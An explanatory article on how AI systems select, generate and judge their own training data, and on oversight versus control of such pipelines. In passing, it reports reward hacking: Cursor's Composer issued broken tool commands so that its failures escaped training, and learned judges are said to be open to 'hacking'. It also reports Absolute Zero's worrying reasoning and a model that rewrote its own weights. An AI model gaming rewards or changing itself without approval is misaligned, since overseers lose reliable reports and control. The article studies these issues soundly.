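# AI systems that choose and update their own training data

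## What does it mean for an AI system to choose its own training data?

The abilities of the AI models behind today's chatbots and coding assistants depend heavily on the examples used to train them. Developers assemble text, images, tasks and feedback, and a training procedure adjusts the model until it does well on them. For most of the field's history, people assembled this data themselves. An AI system chooses its own training data when the model, or software around it, takes over some of this work and decides which examples the next version learns from.

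Researchers give different accounts of how much control over training has passed from people to AI systems. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes learning in current AI as "outsourced" to human experts, who find and curate the data and work out the training recipe by trial and error. It proposes giving this work to a controller built into the system. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) outlines the opposite extreme, in which people start the system once and it then gathers data, trains and evaluates itself in repeated rounds. Most working systems fall somewhere between the two, and placing them requires a little background on training.

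### How data changes a model

These models are built on a neural network, a very large set of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths, called weights, are numbers, such as -0.180 and 0.191 in the example that opens Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*. Even a specialist would struggle to tell from the weights what the model does.

Each training step runs the model on an example, measures the error in its output, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(x; θ), where x is the example, L is the error on it, ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is a small step size. Everything the model learns from the world comes in through x, so whoever decides which examples appear, and how often, has a large influence on the final weights.

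Developers first pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). A text model usually learns to predict the next fragment of a document, which needs no labels because the document already contains the answer. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task.

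Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as radiological images or well-written answers to customers' questions. People can write or review the whole dataset, though developers increasingly use synthetic data (examples produced by a model or another program).

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. The score, or reward, may reflect human preferences or come from a verifier, a program or model that decides whether an answer is correct. The model produces its own training examples by attempting tasks, but it does not choose them as long as people set the tasks and the scoring.

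### Seven decisions

Yang and colleagues divide a self-improving system into data acquisition, data selection, optimisation of the model and refinement of its answers during use, with automatic evaluation throughout. That division suits a survey of techniques. For finding out who is in charge it is a bit coarse, since "selection" covers several choices that different parties can make. Splitting it further, and leaving out whatever does not touch the weights, gives seven decisions:

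1. Source: where the examples come from, for instance the web, users, a simulator or the model's own output.
2. Filter: which of the collected examples to throw away.
3. Mix: how large a share each kind of material gets.
4. Difficulty: how hard the tasks are, and in what order they come.
5. Labels or reward: what counts as a right answer or a good attempt.
6. Time of update: when training runs.
7. Acceptance: whether the retrained model replaces the old one. The checkpoint where this happens is an update gate.

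Suppose a retailer runs a model that answers customers' messages, about 50,000 conversations a week. Every Sunday the model goes through the week's conversations, picks 2,000 to learn from, and marks the replies in them as good or bad. A scheduled program fine-tunes the model on those 2,000, then runs a held-out evaluation of 500 test questions that the model never trains on and cannot access. If the score has not fallen, the new version goes into service on Monday morning.

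The retailer's staff settled the source when they restricted training to the company's own conversations. They did not settle the data focus, which consists of the filter (which of the available data the model trains on), the mix (how often it trains on each kind) and the difficulty. If p(x) is how common a kind of example is in the source, and w(x) is how strongly the selection favours it, the model in effect trains on a distribution proportional to w(x)p(x). Changing w cannot add anything the source lacks, but it can make almost anything in the source dominate training or drop out of it.

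Suppose refund disputes make up a fifth of the retailer's conversations, but only 40 of the 2,000 that the model selects. Their share of the training set is then 2%, a tenth of their share in the source. This change would not violate a rule that covers only sources, because every selected conversation is real and came from the approved source.

The distinction between where an example comes from and what it is about is less clear when a model writes its own examples. Yang and colleagues rank ways of acquiring data from most to least reliant on existing material: searching a fixed stock such as a web archive, acting in an environment and recording what happens, and generating examples outright. When a model generates an example, it determines both the source and the subject in one step.

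### Who holds each decision

A decision about training data can be held by people, by the surrounding pipeline (the programs and other models that collect, filter and schedule the data), or by the model being trained. Here, a party "holds" a decision if its output settles the individual cases. The term doesn't imply wishes or intentions. People nearly always wrote the rules beforehand, so writing the rules isn't enough to count as holding the decision.

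Much of the literature doesn't distinguish the model from the pipeline around it. Yang and colleagues, for example, call a process self-improvement if the loop runs without ongoing human annotation, even when separate teacher models or verifiers do part of the work. The distinction matters in practice because a fixed filter always returns the same result for the same example, so an engineer can test it once and know what it does. When the model does the filtering, each update to the model may also change the filter.

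The table shows a typical arrangement for a hand-curated model, an automated pipeline, and a self-training loop. In a self-training loop, a model produces or selects data and trains on it, and the updated model then repeats the cycle.

| Decision | Hand-curated model | Automated pipeline | Self-training loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | People | People name the sources; the pipeline collects | Model, by writing examples |
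| Filter | People | Pipeline | Model, or a verifier in the pipeline |
| Mix | People | Pipeline, within limits people set | Model |
| Difficulty | People | Pipeline | Model |
| Labels or reward | People | Pipeline, from a verifier or users' reactions | Model, or a verifier in the pipeline |
| Time of update | People | Pipeline, on a schedule | Pipeline, on a schedule |
| Acceptance | People | People, using the pipeline's test results | Pipeline, by test score |

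Real systems rarely fit one column. The retailer's model controls the filter, mix, difficulty and labels, while people control the source and the pipeline controls the last two. In Airbnb's customer-support system, by contrast, people control the labels and a language model filters the examples. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how 40 human support agents labeled the model's suggestions as they served customers, over more than 5,000 cases. They recorded which of two replies was better, whether they used it, whether the documents behind it were relevant, and what was missing. A language model then removed 14.3% of the examples from the training data for the components that find and rank documents, and 34.5% from the training data for the component that writes replies.

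So a program discarded about a third of the examples before they reached the reply-writing model, even though the system is promoted for its use of human feedback. With the filter, the search component found 70.8% of the relevant documents, compared with 67.0% without it. Citations also improved slightly, but the helpfulness and correctness of the replies did not measurably change. The company took these measurements itself, on its own pilot. The larger change may have been in timing, since the earlier process took three months per update and the new one runs weekly.

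Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has moved much further towards the middle column. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours and involves no manual labelling. Cursor converts users' reactions to its Composer model into rewards, updates the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the new version.

The same account describes an episode that the table doesn't fully capture. Cursor's pipeline originally discarded any example in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Training then pushed Composer towards issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures never counted against it. Although the filter was formally part of the pipeline, Composer's behaviour was determining which of its failures reached training. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by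 counting broken commands as failures. A full account of who chooses the data has to include this kind of influence as well as who is formally assigned the choice.

### Weights and notes

A system can also change its behaviour without training. A leading model's weights normally stay fixed once developers deploy it, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. When Anthropic's assistant Claude seems to remember a user, it is looking up information from earlier chats that software has stored in a separate database. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) likewise distinguishes a model's parameters (its weights) from its context, which includes instructions and long-term memory.

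Saving a note and updating the weights are very different changes for anyone supervising the system. A note such as "this customer prefers email" is text that an employee of the retailer can read, correct or delete, and it matters only in conversations where the software retrieves it. Monday's new weights affect every conversation, and they have no separate entry for each lesson. New training can also overwrite old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A system that only keeps notes is choosing some of its future inputs, but not its training data.

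Notes that a model keeps during use can later become training data. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method that two Google researchers presented in October 2026. The model holds new information in short-term memory during use, and the method moves that information into the weights during a scheduled offline "sleep" phase. The method then trains the model further on samples that the model generates and a filter selects, under rules that people still define.

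A model's weights can also be changed without training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports on a November 2026 experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, with the training tools switched off. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. This is an early result on a narrow task. The model withdrew its edit at the end of five of the eight reported sessions, and the newspaper found no independent replication. An edit like this leaves no training set to inspect, only the decision whether to accept it, and the researchers ask that a person approve every model made this way.

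### Oversight and control

People who do not make a decision themselves can either watch it or be in a position to stop or change it. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) call these oversight and control, and criticize regulations and standards for confusing the two. They define control, using a definition from the management literature, as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Control works before or during an event, while oversight, as they use the term, mostly works afterwards or at the level of policy, by detecting failures, repairing them or giving someone a reason to avoid the next one. They note that oversight can also prevent failures, but only through some form of control.

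Suppose an engineer at the retailer receives a report every Tuesday on which conversations the model selected, a day after the new version starts answering customers. That is oversight. If the new version cannot go live until she releases it, she also has control, at least formally. Whether she has control in practice depends on what information she can see and how long she has to review it. Manheim and Homewood warn about arrangements where a person is present to tick a box in what is really an automated process. An engineer with a single test score, an "approve" button and ten minutes on a Sunday night would be in roughly that position.

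Restoring last week's weights is a partial substitute, and usually an easy one if the company has kept a copy. But customers have already received the faulty version's replies, and a week of conversations shaped by that version remains in the pool from which the model will select its training data next Sunday.

### A matter of degree

All this makes "autonomous" a poor yes-or-no label. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that leading companies disagree on what recursive self-improvement means. Some include any feedback from AI into the improvement of a model, while others include only AI doing the job entirely by itself. Anthropic's figure for September 2026 is that Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, under human supervision. That work counts as self-improvement under the first definition but not the second.

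*A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes six levels of autonomy, modelled on the standard for self-driving cars. At level 2, an AI agent carries out steps in a pipeline that people designed. At level 3, it designs the pipeline under supervision, and at level 4 it works without supervision. The survey places current work in the transition from level 2 to level 3. The levels cover data work in general, including databases and business analysis, and they describe an agent's autonomy better than a single word does.

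For training data, though, a single level still leaves out too much. One system might write all its own tasks but wait for a person to approve each new version. Another might learn only from examples that people picked, yet retrain and release itself every few hours. It is not obvious which should be rated at the higher level. The first could fill its training set with bad data, but the review before release could catch the problem if the tests measure the right thing. The second has better data, but nobody reviews its new versions before release.

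## How did the choice of data pass from people to automated pipelines?

Developers gradually handed the choice of training data to software, mostly because there was far more data than people could label or read. At each step they still set the criteria, such as a scoring guide, a cut-off or a target benchmark, and used software to apply them to individual examples.

### Active learning

Long before chatbots, researchers training classifiers had plenty of raw examples but too little money to label them all. Active learning is a way to spend that money on the examples the model is least certain about. People first label a small random batch. The model trains on it and predicts a label for every remaining example. Software then sends the examples with the least certain predictions to people for labelling, the model trains on the new labels, and the cycle repeats.

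The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the model gives each possible label y of an example x the probability p(y|x), the entropy in bits is

H(x) = −Σ_y p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x)

Suppose the retailer trains a model to sort messages into refund disputes and everything else. If the model gives a message a 50% probability of being a dispute, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two labels. At 95%, the entropy is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits, so a person will label the 50% message and may never see the 95% one.

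People still set the categories and the budget, and they supply every label. The model's output determines which examples they look at, and entropy measures only how confident the model is, not whether it is right. If the first batch contained no disputes in Spanish, the model might put all of them in the wrong category with 95% confidence. Nobody would then label one, and the next round would repeat the mistake. Garbled messages, by contrast, use up the budget because the model's confidence stays near 50% no matter how many of them people label.

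Active learning of this kind is of little use in pretraining, which needs no human labels. Developers who pretrain on web data have the cruder problem of deciding what to throw away.

### Filtering with a model's ratings

The first filters were rules that anyone could read. One well-known data set, C4, dropped every line that lacked a closing punctuation mark. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that this rule alone removes around 30% of the text. FineWeb is a public collection of 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Its developers used milder rules of this kind, then built a smaller collection, FineWeb-Edu, by a different method:

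1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, scored 460,000 randomly chosen pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. It followed a written rubric, which gives a third point, for example, to a coherent page that introduces key concepts from school curricula.
2. The developers trained a much smaller model to reproduce these scores. An existing program turned each page into a list of numbers, and a linear formula, fitted on 410,000 of the rated pages, turned the numbers into a score.
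3. The small model scored all of FineWeb, which took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, and rounded each score to a whole number.
4. Software kept the pages that scored 3 or more. They came to 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original.

Running the large model on the whole web would take too much computing, so it rates a sample and the small model extends its ratings to everything else. A model with 1.71 billion weights, trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, scored 37% on the exam questions of the MMLU benchmark, against 33% for one trained on plain FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%. These gains are perhaps unsurprising, since the pages chosen resemble school lessons and the benchmarks test similar material.

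People wrote the rubric, picked the model that applied it, and set the threshold by comparing benchmark scores. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), the same classifier keeps 5.4 trillion tokens with a threshold of 2, which is 4.1 trillion more than with a threshold of 3.

A consistent error in the ratings is harder to notice than a badly placed threshold. A human annotator who misjudges one page adds or removes only that page, but if the rating model marks down a whole style of writing, the small classifier learns to do the same and applies it to every such page in the collection. The developers' check could not have caught this. The classifier's F1 score, which counts both missed pages and false alarms, was 82%, but the developers calculated it using Llama's ratings as the correct answers, so it measures agreement with Llama.

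The developers published comparisons that show some side effects. FineWeb-Edu has more about education and history than FineWeb, and less about business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on it predict informal writing much worse. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, rose from 247 to 575 on a set of tweets in African American English and from 99 to 192 on the matching set of tweets by white users. The rubric does not mention dialect. The developers had told Llama to concentrate on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour technical pages such as abstracts of scientific papers. Even so, the models trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted scientific papers better than those trained on FineWeb.

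The language of the instructions can also shift the scores. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes how an Arabic model was built, compares English and Arabic versions of an educational rubric on 10,000 web pages. The two versions agreed on most pages, but the Arabic one tended to give lower scores, which would remove more pages under a fixed cut-off.

### Filtering by resemblance

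A related method uses examples instead of a rubric. Developers choose a small reference set of text they consider good, train a classifier to distinguish it from ordinary web pages, and keep the pages that the classifier rates as most similar to the reference set. DCLM, a collection of 3.8 trillion tokens, was built this way. Part of its reference set came from high-scoring posts on a Reddit forum for simple explanations (*SmolLM2*, 2025), so Reddit users' votes helped determine which pages were kept.

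It is natural to assume that this method finds pages that look like the reference set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that it often doesn't. An ideal classifier gives a page x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref and p_web are how common such a page is in the reference set and on the web. Take a kind of page that makes up 1% of both. It scores 0.5. A rarer kind, with 0.1% of the reference set and 0.01% of the web, scores 0.91, so the filter keeps it first although the reference set contains ten times as much of the other. The score rewards distance from the ordinary web as much as closeness to the chosen examples.

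When Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million weights on increasingly strict selections, accuracy on school science questions generally rose. But the models eventually got worse at predicting the reference set itself, in some cases worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages. The researchers' explanation is that the filter also favours the part of the reference set least like the web, which happens to resemble the benchmarks. The method is therefore useful, but for a different reason from the one developers usually give. The reference set that worked best for a benchmark of science questions was the benchmark's own collection of questions. A developer's choice of reference set thus largely determines which tests the model will do well on.

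Filters of both kinds are now routine. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a new model that still trains on FineWeb-Edu. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (October 2026) follows earlier work in keeping the top 10% of pages in each language. The human contribution can be quite small. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), researchers labelled 50 texts by hand and added 50 translated ones that kept their FineWeb-Edu scores. They used those 100 texts to choose the language model that would rate a larger set, then trained the filter on that set.

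### Automatic mixing

Besides filtering individual pages, developers have to decide how much of each kind of material to use. For a long time they did this by intuition or by training many models on different mixtures. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) replaced these methods with an optimisation procedure and tested it on The Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, or "domains".

DoReMi first trains a small reference model on an initial mixture. It then trains a second small model, the proxy, while adjusting the share αᵢ of each domain i. The objective is

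min_θ max_α Σᵢ αᵢ · (1/Nᵢ) Σ_{x in Dᵢ} [ℓ_θ(x) − ℓ_ref(x)]

Here Dᵢ is the text of domain i, Nᵢ is its length in tokens, and ℓ_θ(x) and ℓ_ref(x) are the losses of the proxy and the reference model on example x. The difference between them, the excess loss, estimates how much the proxy still has to learn. The inner maximum moves weight towards the domain with the largest excess loss, and the outer minimum trains the proxy to reduce that loss. DoReMi then averages the domain weights over the run and uses the result to mix the data for a much larger model.

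At each step, the procedure multiplies each domain's share by e raised to the power of its excess loss, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Two domains that start at 50% each, with excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1, move to about 55% and 45% after one step.

Subtracting the reference model's error addresses active learning's weakness with garbled messages, because random noise is hard for both models and so has low excess loss. When Xie and colleagues skipped the subtraction and favoured the domains that were hardest for the proxy, the resulting model was worse than the baseline on all 22 domains.

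The full method used a proxy model with 280 million weights to set the data mixture for a model with 8 billion. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points, and it reached the baseline's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer training steps. Finding the mixture took 8% as much computation as training the large model.

People still defined the domains, set the starting mixture and chose the size of the proxy. The last of these looks like a question of budget, but it changed the mixture drastically:

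| Domain in The Pile | Default share | With 280-million-weight proxy | With 1-billion-weight proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 11.2% | 60.6% | 12.0% |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 12.5% | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| PubMed Abstracts (medicine) | 8.5% | 1.1% | 14.6% |
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 10.5% | 0.4% | 3.8% |

The larger proxy gave a smaller gain, and Xie and colleagues suspect that the optimisation works less well at that size. Still, both mixtures beat the default in every domain. A developer who looked only at the scores could have approved either one, although their shares of medical abstracts differed by a factor of thirteen.

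The choice of how much of each source or language to include has passed to pipelines less completely than filtering has. SmolLM2's mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM came from testing different ratios, and the multilingual work of October 2026 kept the language proportions already in the data.

### AI feedback in place of human preferences

After pretraining, developers have to teach a model which answers are better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and a separate preference model learns to predict their choices and supplies the reward, so people label only a sample of the replies. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) removed human labels about harm altogether. The team at Anthropic replaced them with 16 written principles, called the "constitution".

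The method has two stages. In the first, a model answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful, criticises its answer using a randomly drawn principle, and rewrites it. Developers fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers. In the second, the fine-tuned model produces two replies to each prompt, and a judging model compares them using a principle, such as choosing the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probabilities the judge assigns to the two replies become the label. Developers train a preference model on these labels, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before.

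The AI judge replaced people for comparisons about harmlessness but not for those about helpfulness. It supplied 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, and people supplied 135,296 helpfulness comparisons. A model had also written 140,335 of the prompts used for the harmlessness comparisons.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as less harmful than models trained on human labels, but the comparison wasn't quite even. The workers who made the older labels had instructions to pick the more harmless reply, which rewarded evasive answers, while those who tested the new models had instructions to prefer replies that engaged with the question. The flaw in the older instructions had affected a whole data set, much as a flaw in a rubric does.

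Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles "in a fairly ad hoc" way, for research purposes. The 16 principles were drawn at random, so each was used for about 11,400 comparisons. When training went on too long, the models became overly harsh or added stock reassurance to most of their answers to hostile prompts, telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. An advantage of the method is that developers can change a sentence and relabel all the comparisons without hiring anyone.

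Less visible settings also affect the trained model. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and models trained on them gave more extreme responses. The developers therefore limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so a judgment made with 98% confidence entered the data as 60%.

### A judge inside pretraining

Constitutional AI does not change pretraining. Meta's Self-Improving Pretraining, from January 2026, uses a judging model at that stage too. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) cut documents into passages of 128 tokens. For each passage, the model in training writes up to 16 continuations of the preceding text. The candidates also include the original passage or a stronger model's rewrite of it, depending on the experiment. The judging model scores them all, and training moves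 the model in training towards the best and away from the worst.

In ordinary pretraining the original document is the only right answer, but here it is at most one of several candidates. Early in training the judge mostly picks the original or the rewrite, because the new model's attempts are poor. Later it picks the model's own text more and more often, so the original increasingly serves only as a starting point.

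Tan and colleagues mostly continued training an existing model with 1.4 billion weights. When they optimised for quality, a judge preferred the new model's continuations to the original's in 86.3% of comparisons. Optimising for factual accuracy raised the average factuality score from 42.3 to 57.6, and optimising for safety raised the average safety score from 76.9 to 91.1.

The first of these figures is probably too high, because GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, acted as judge in both the quality training and the evaluation, using the same prompt. A model trained to satisfy a particular judge ought to score well with that judge. The average over eight standard benchmarks, which have fixed answers and involve no judge, also rose, but by less, from 47.6 to 50.8. The safety result is somewhat more independent, since a different model, a fine-tuned Llama, was the judge in training.

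Here, people mainly decided the wording of the prompts. The factuality prompt explains at length what counts as an error and what to excuse. The safety prompt just asks whether the text is safe without defining "safe", so the meaning comes from the judge's earlier training. Qualities the prompts leave out tend not to improve, and Tan and colleagues found that optimising for safety did not improve factuality. They also read some of the Llama judge's decisions and noticed that it initially favoured continuations that felt finished over ones that fitted the context. If they had missed this preference, it would have shaped every passage in the run. Further training of the judge reduced it.

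### Decisions that nobody reviews

The Meta experiments show why there is too much output for people to check. Comparing 16 continuations with one another takes 120 judgments per passage, or about 61 million over 2,000 training steps of 256 passages each. FineWeb-Edu rounds its scores, so it drops a page scoring 2.4 and keeps one scoring 2.6, and no person looks at either. Researchers who inspect a filter's choices read very few of them. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), for instance, describes an analysis of the 20 pages that rose furthest in the ranking and the 20 that fell furthest when the classifier changed. Some systems now also automate data preparation and update planning, as *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) does with AI agents.

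People do review benchmark scores, but these measure the model trained on the selected data and contain almost no information about the data the pipeline discarded. FineWeb's developers met this problem early, when they removed duplicate pages across all 96 snapshots of the web at once. They expected a clear improvement and got almost none. So they took one old snapshot, trained one model on the 10% that had survived and another on text from the 90% that had been deleted, and found that the deleted text produced the better model. Reading samples confirmed this, as the surviving pages had more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords.

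They ran that check because the score had disappointed them. The educational filter raised the scores, so its developers had no similar reason to examine the 13.7 trillion tokens it removed.

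## How does a model write its own training data and update itself?

Filtering and mixing pipelines mostly choose among texts that people wrote. In some newer designs, the model writes the training material, and a program then trains the model on it. The hard part is checking the material's quality, because a model can easily write many examples, many of which may be wrong or useless. To check it, SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models) trains a copy of the model on the new material and tests the copy, Absolute Zero runs computer code, and self-rewarding models use the model's own judgement.

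### SEAL

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) compares its method to a student rewriting lecture notes before an exam. Training on the raw text barely improved the model's answers. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, correctly answered 32.7% of questions about short passages from a reading-comprehension data set without seeing the passages, and 33.5% after training on the relevant passage.

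SEAL therefore has the model rewrite the passage first, and the team calls the result a "self-edit". An inner loop uses it to update the weights:

1. The model receives a passage C and an instruction to list several implications of it.
2. It writes a self-edit SE, a list of statements that follow from the passage or restate it.
3. A program fine-tunes the model on the passage and the self-edit, which turns the weights θ into θ′. To save computing, it trains a small add-on to the weights and leaves the rest alone.
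4. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

An outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. The model writes five self-edits for each passage, and the program makes five updated copies of the model, one per self-edit. The self-edit behind the best-scoring copy earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. The program then fine-tunes the original model to write more self-edits like the winner. It discards the five copies, so the original model gets better at writing self-edits but doesn't keep the facts the copies learned from the practice passages.

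The value of a self-edit depends on the weights of the model that trains on it, so notes that help one version may do nothing for the next. For this reason Zweiger and colleagues generated and scored new self-edits with the current model in every round. Two rounds of 50 passages each gave these results:

| Training material | Correct answers, one passage at a time | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
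|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and notes by the model before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and notes by the model after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

SEAL leads GPT-4.1, a much larger model from OpenAI, by only 0.7 points on single passages, which is too small to mean much. With 200 passages it leads by 4.4 points, but the small model's notes were already ahead in that setting before the outer loop began. The clearest evidence for the outer loop is the rise from 39.7% to 47.0%. Part of that rise probably comes from longer notes, since training made the notes more detailed and simply asking for longer notes also helped.

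The team also tried SEAL on puzzles from ARC, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other. Here the self-edit specifies whether to add rotated, flipped or resized versions of the example grids, how fast to learn, and how many times to go through the data. The team trained a model with 1 billion weights on 11 puzzles, then had it write five self-edits for each of 8 new ones. Of these 40 attempts, 29 led to a correct answer (72.5%), compared with 8 (20%) without the outer loop. The team had picked puzzles that this small model could solve with the right settings, and a human-designed configuration solved all of them. The experiment therefore shows a model learning to choose well among options that people defined, though not yet as well as those people did.

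SEAL needs questions with known answers for every passage it trains on. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these questions too, while the passage is in its context. The passage would then be the only outside check. The method is also slow, because scoring one self-edit means training and testing a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Scoring 250 self-edits one after another would take two to three hours.

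People also wrote the instruction that tells SEAL's model to list implications. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) instead has the model write its own instructions for what to produce from a passage. It also defines a self-edit more broadly, as the whole procedure that changes the system. By that definition, SEAL's developers made part of every self-edit when they decided to add the original passage to the training set.

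### Absolute Zero

SEAL starts from texts that people supply. The system that Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built starts from a single trivial program, which returns whatever input it receives. One model both proposes tasks and solves them, and the programming language Python checks the results:

1. The model sees some of its earlier tasks, with an instruction to make a different one. It writes a short program p and an input i.
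2. Python runs the program and records the output, o = p(i). The pipeline rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages, or give different outputs on two runs.
3. The pipeline hides part of the task. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of inputs and outputs.
4. Python checks the answer, and reinforcement learning updates the model for both of its roles.

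Suppose the model writes a program that returns the second-largest number in a list, and chooses the input [3, 9, 4]. Python runs the program and records the output, 4. If the pipeline hides the input, the solver can answer [3, 9, 4] or another list that works, such as [4, 5], because Python only checks that the program returns 4.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If s is the share of successful attempts at a task, the proposer earns

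r_propose = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

Zhao and colleagues call this a learnability reward, because a task that always fails or always succeeds gives the solver little to learn from. With eight attempts per task it works out as follows:

| Successful attempts | s | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 |

The team describes the reward as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. Taken literally, the formula favours very hard ones, since a single success in eight earns 0.875 and four successes earn only 0.5. But the proposer can't arrange for exactly one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the average reward over many such tasks is

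(1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸

The proposer's reward is highest when q, the solver's success rate on a task, is about 0.26. As the solver improves, familiar tasks become too easy and earn less reward, which pushes the proposer towards harder ones without anyone having to decide when to raise the difficulty.

The reward doesn't measure whether a task is worth learning. Python can confirm that a program returns 4, but a pointless program that the solver gets right a quarter of the time earns as much as a useful one with the same success rate. The results suggest that enough of the tasks were useful. A coding model with 7 billion weights raised its average score on standard coding and maths tests from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected.

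That average combines a narrow lead in coding with a clear deficit in maths. The self-taught model scored 61.6 in coding, against 61.3 for its best rival, and 39.1 in maths, against 45.8 for the best model trained on selected maths problems. Larger models gained more from the method (5.7 points at 3 billion weights, 13.2 at 14 billion). With Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, self-proposed tasks added 3.2 points and a human-selected set added 4.5. The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training, because all of these models had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code.

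Zhao and colleagues report that the Llama version occasionally produced worrying passages in its written reasoning. They call this the "uh-oh moment" and cite it as a reason for more work on safety. Python scores only the answer, so such reasoning doesn't lower the model's score if the answer is right.

### When the model judges its own work

A reply to an angry customer can't be tested by running it, as code can. For such tasks, self-rewarding models score their own answers, and training then favours the answers with the highest scores. The retailer's model does this every Sunday when it marks its own replies as good or bad. Constitutional AI also uses an AI judge, but in a self-rewarding model the judge and the writer are the same model, so every update changes both.

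The method can work because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Suppose a share p of the model's answers are right, and the judge approves a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones. The share of right answers among those approved is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If 60% of the model's answers are right, and the judge approves 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, then 82% of the approved answers are right. Training on the approved answers should improve the model as long as the judge approves right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

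For the tasks in Absolute Zero, Python brings b close to zero. A model that judges its own answers can't guarantee this, and it is likely to make the same mistakes as a judge that it makes as a writer, because the same weights produce both. Suppose the retailer's model has wrongly learned that customers can return opened goods. It answers 40% of questions about returns correctly, and when judging, it approves half of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. Only 27% of the approved answers are then right, so training on them makes the error more common, and the judge's scores don't reveal the problem.

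Some methods use no explicit judge and instead reward the answer that most of the model's attempts agree on, or the answer it gives with the most confidence. Like a judge, these methods can reward wrong answers. If five out of eight attempts reach the same wrong answer, training makes the model more likely to give that answer.

Zweiger and colleagues conclude that all such methods are limited by the model's current ability to evaluate, and they prefer learning from outside data. Zhao and colleagues add that learned judges are prone to "hacking", where a model finds outputs that score well but aren't good. Without an outside verifier, a model can become more consistent at what it already recognises as right, but it cannot discover that its standard is wrong. The retailer's one outside check is its set of 500 held-out questions. If none of them is about opened goods, the faulty version will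 probably pass.

### System M

SEAL, Absolute Zero and self-rewarding models all follow a training procedure that people fixed in advance. Dupoux and colleagues propose a system that changes its procedure as it runs. One part, System A, learns by observing, for example by predicting what comes next in a video. Another, System B, learns from the results of its actions. A third, System M, controls which of the two runs, what data it uses, and whether it is learning or only operating.

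System M does not process images or motor commands itself. It monitors a small number of signals about the state of the other parts:

- signs of how learning is going, such as prediction error, confidence, novelty and rate of progress
- alerts from built-in detectors, for instance for a face looking at the system or an object approaching fast
- in a robot, signals from the body, such as a low energy level

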